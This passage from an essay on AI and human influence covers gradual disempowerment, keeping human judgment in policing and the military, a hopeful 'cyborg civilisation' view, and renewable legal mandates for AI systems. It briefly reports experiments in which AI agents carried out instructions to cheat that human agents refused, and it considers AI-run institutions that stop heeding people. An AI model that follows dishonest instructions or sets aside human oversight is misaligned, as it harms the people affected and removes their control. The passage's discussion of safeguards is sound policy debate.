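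There is a good case for keeping people in jobs where the ability to refuse matters more than speed, such as judging, policing and commanding troops. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, human agents refused many instructions to cheat that AI agents carried out. A state could keep human soldiers for the same reason, even if machines fought better. In *Reclaiming human freedom in an age of rising authoritarianism and artificial intelligence*, Minow (2026) likewise wants to preserve human judgment and participation as AI spreads through policing, medicine and government.

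This protection is expensive, and its cost grows as AI improves. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if only some countries accept the cost, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps unless countries agree on them internationally, and say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

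### The case for a cyborg civilisation

In the hopeful view, AI could give most people many choices they have never had. They now spend much of their lives at work they would not choose, because they need the money, and nobody can choose peace or a stable climate alone. AI could change this if it produced enough for everyone and helped people reach agreements that they cannot reach today. Even Carvalho (2025), whose essay is about the danger that AI will destroy democratic institutions, thinks AI could bring abundance and unprecedented human freedom.

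People would still help decide what a hybrid society should aim for. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sandberg imagines taking ethical advice from smarter entities but also debating it with them. He notes that the case for equality between men and women took many arguments, novels, jokes and songs, rather than one decisive argument. AI could join a conversation like that without ending it. He would make safety and prosperity as predictable as possible but leave culture open, because a society that makes its values permanent also makes the mistakes in them permanent. If the Romans had done so, compassion would count for little today.

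Sandberg also hopes that AI can become reliable enough for people to depend on it safely. If each system's error rate is low enough, combining several imperfect systems produces a much more reliable one. As with Condorcet's voters, the gain depends on the systems making different mistakes.

This future also differs from the ant story, in which Conitzer deliberately leaves out the possibility that people merge with AI. The ants can never understand what their helpers know. People who extend their own thinking with AI might understand enough to take part in the decisions, even if no unaided person could.

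Anyone who holds the hopeful view still has to explain why AI-run institutions would keep listening to people they no longer needed. One answer is to create that need by law. From 1689, England's Parliament authorised the discipline of its standing army for only about a year at a time, so the Crown had to keep seeking its consent. A society could similarly let the budgets and legal powers of its most important AI systems expire unless citizens or their representatives renewed them. That would replace some of the influence that people once had through their work. But people could really refuse only if they could manage without the systems for a while, so they would have to maintain the skills and spare institutions to do so.
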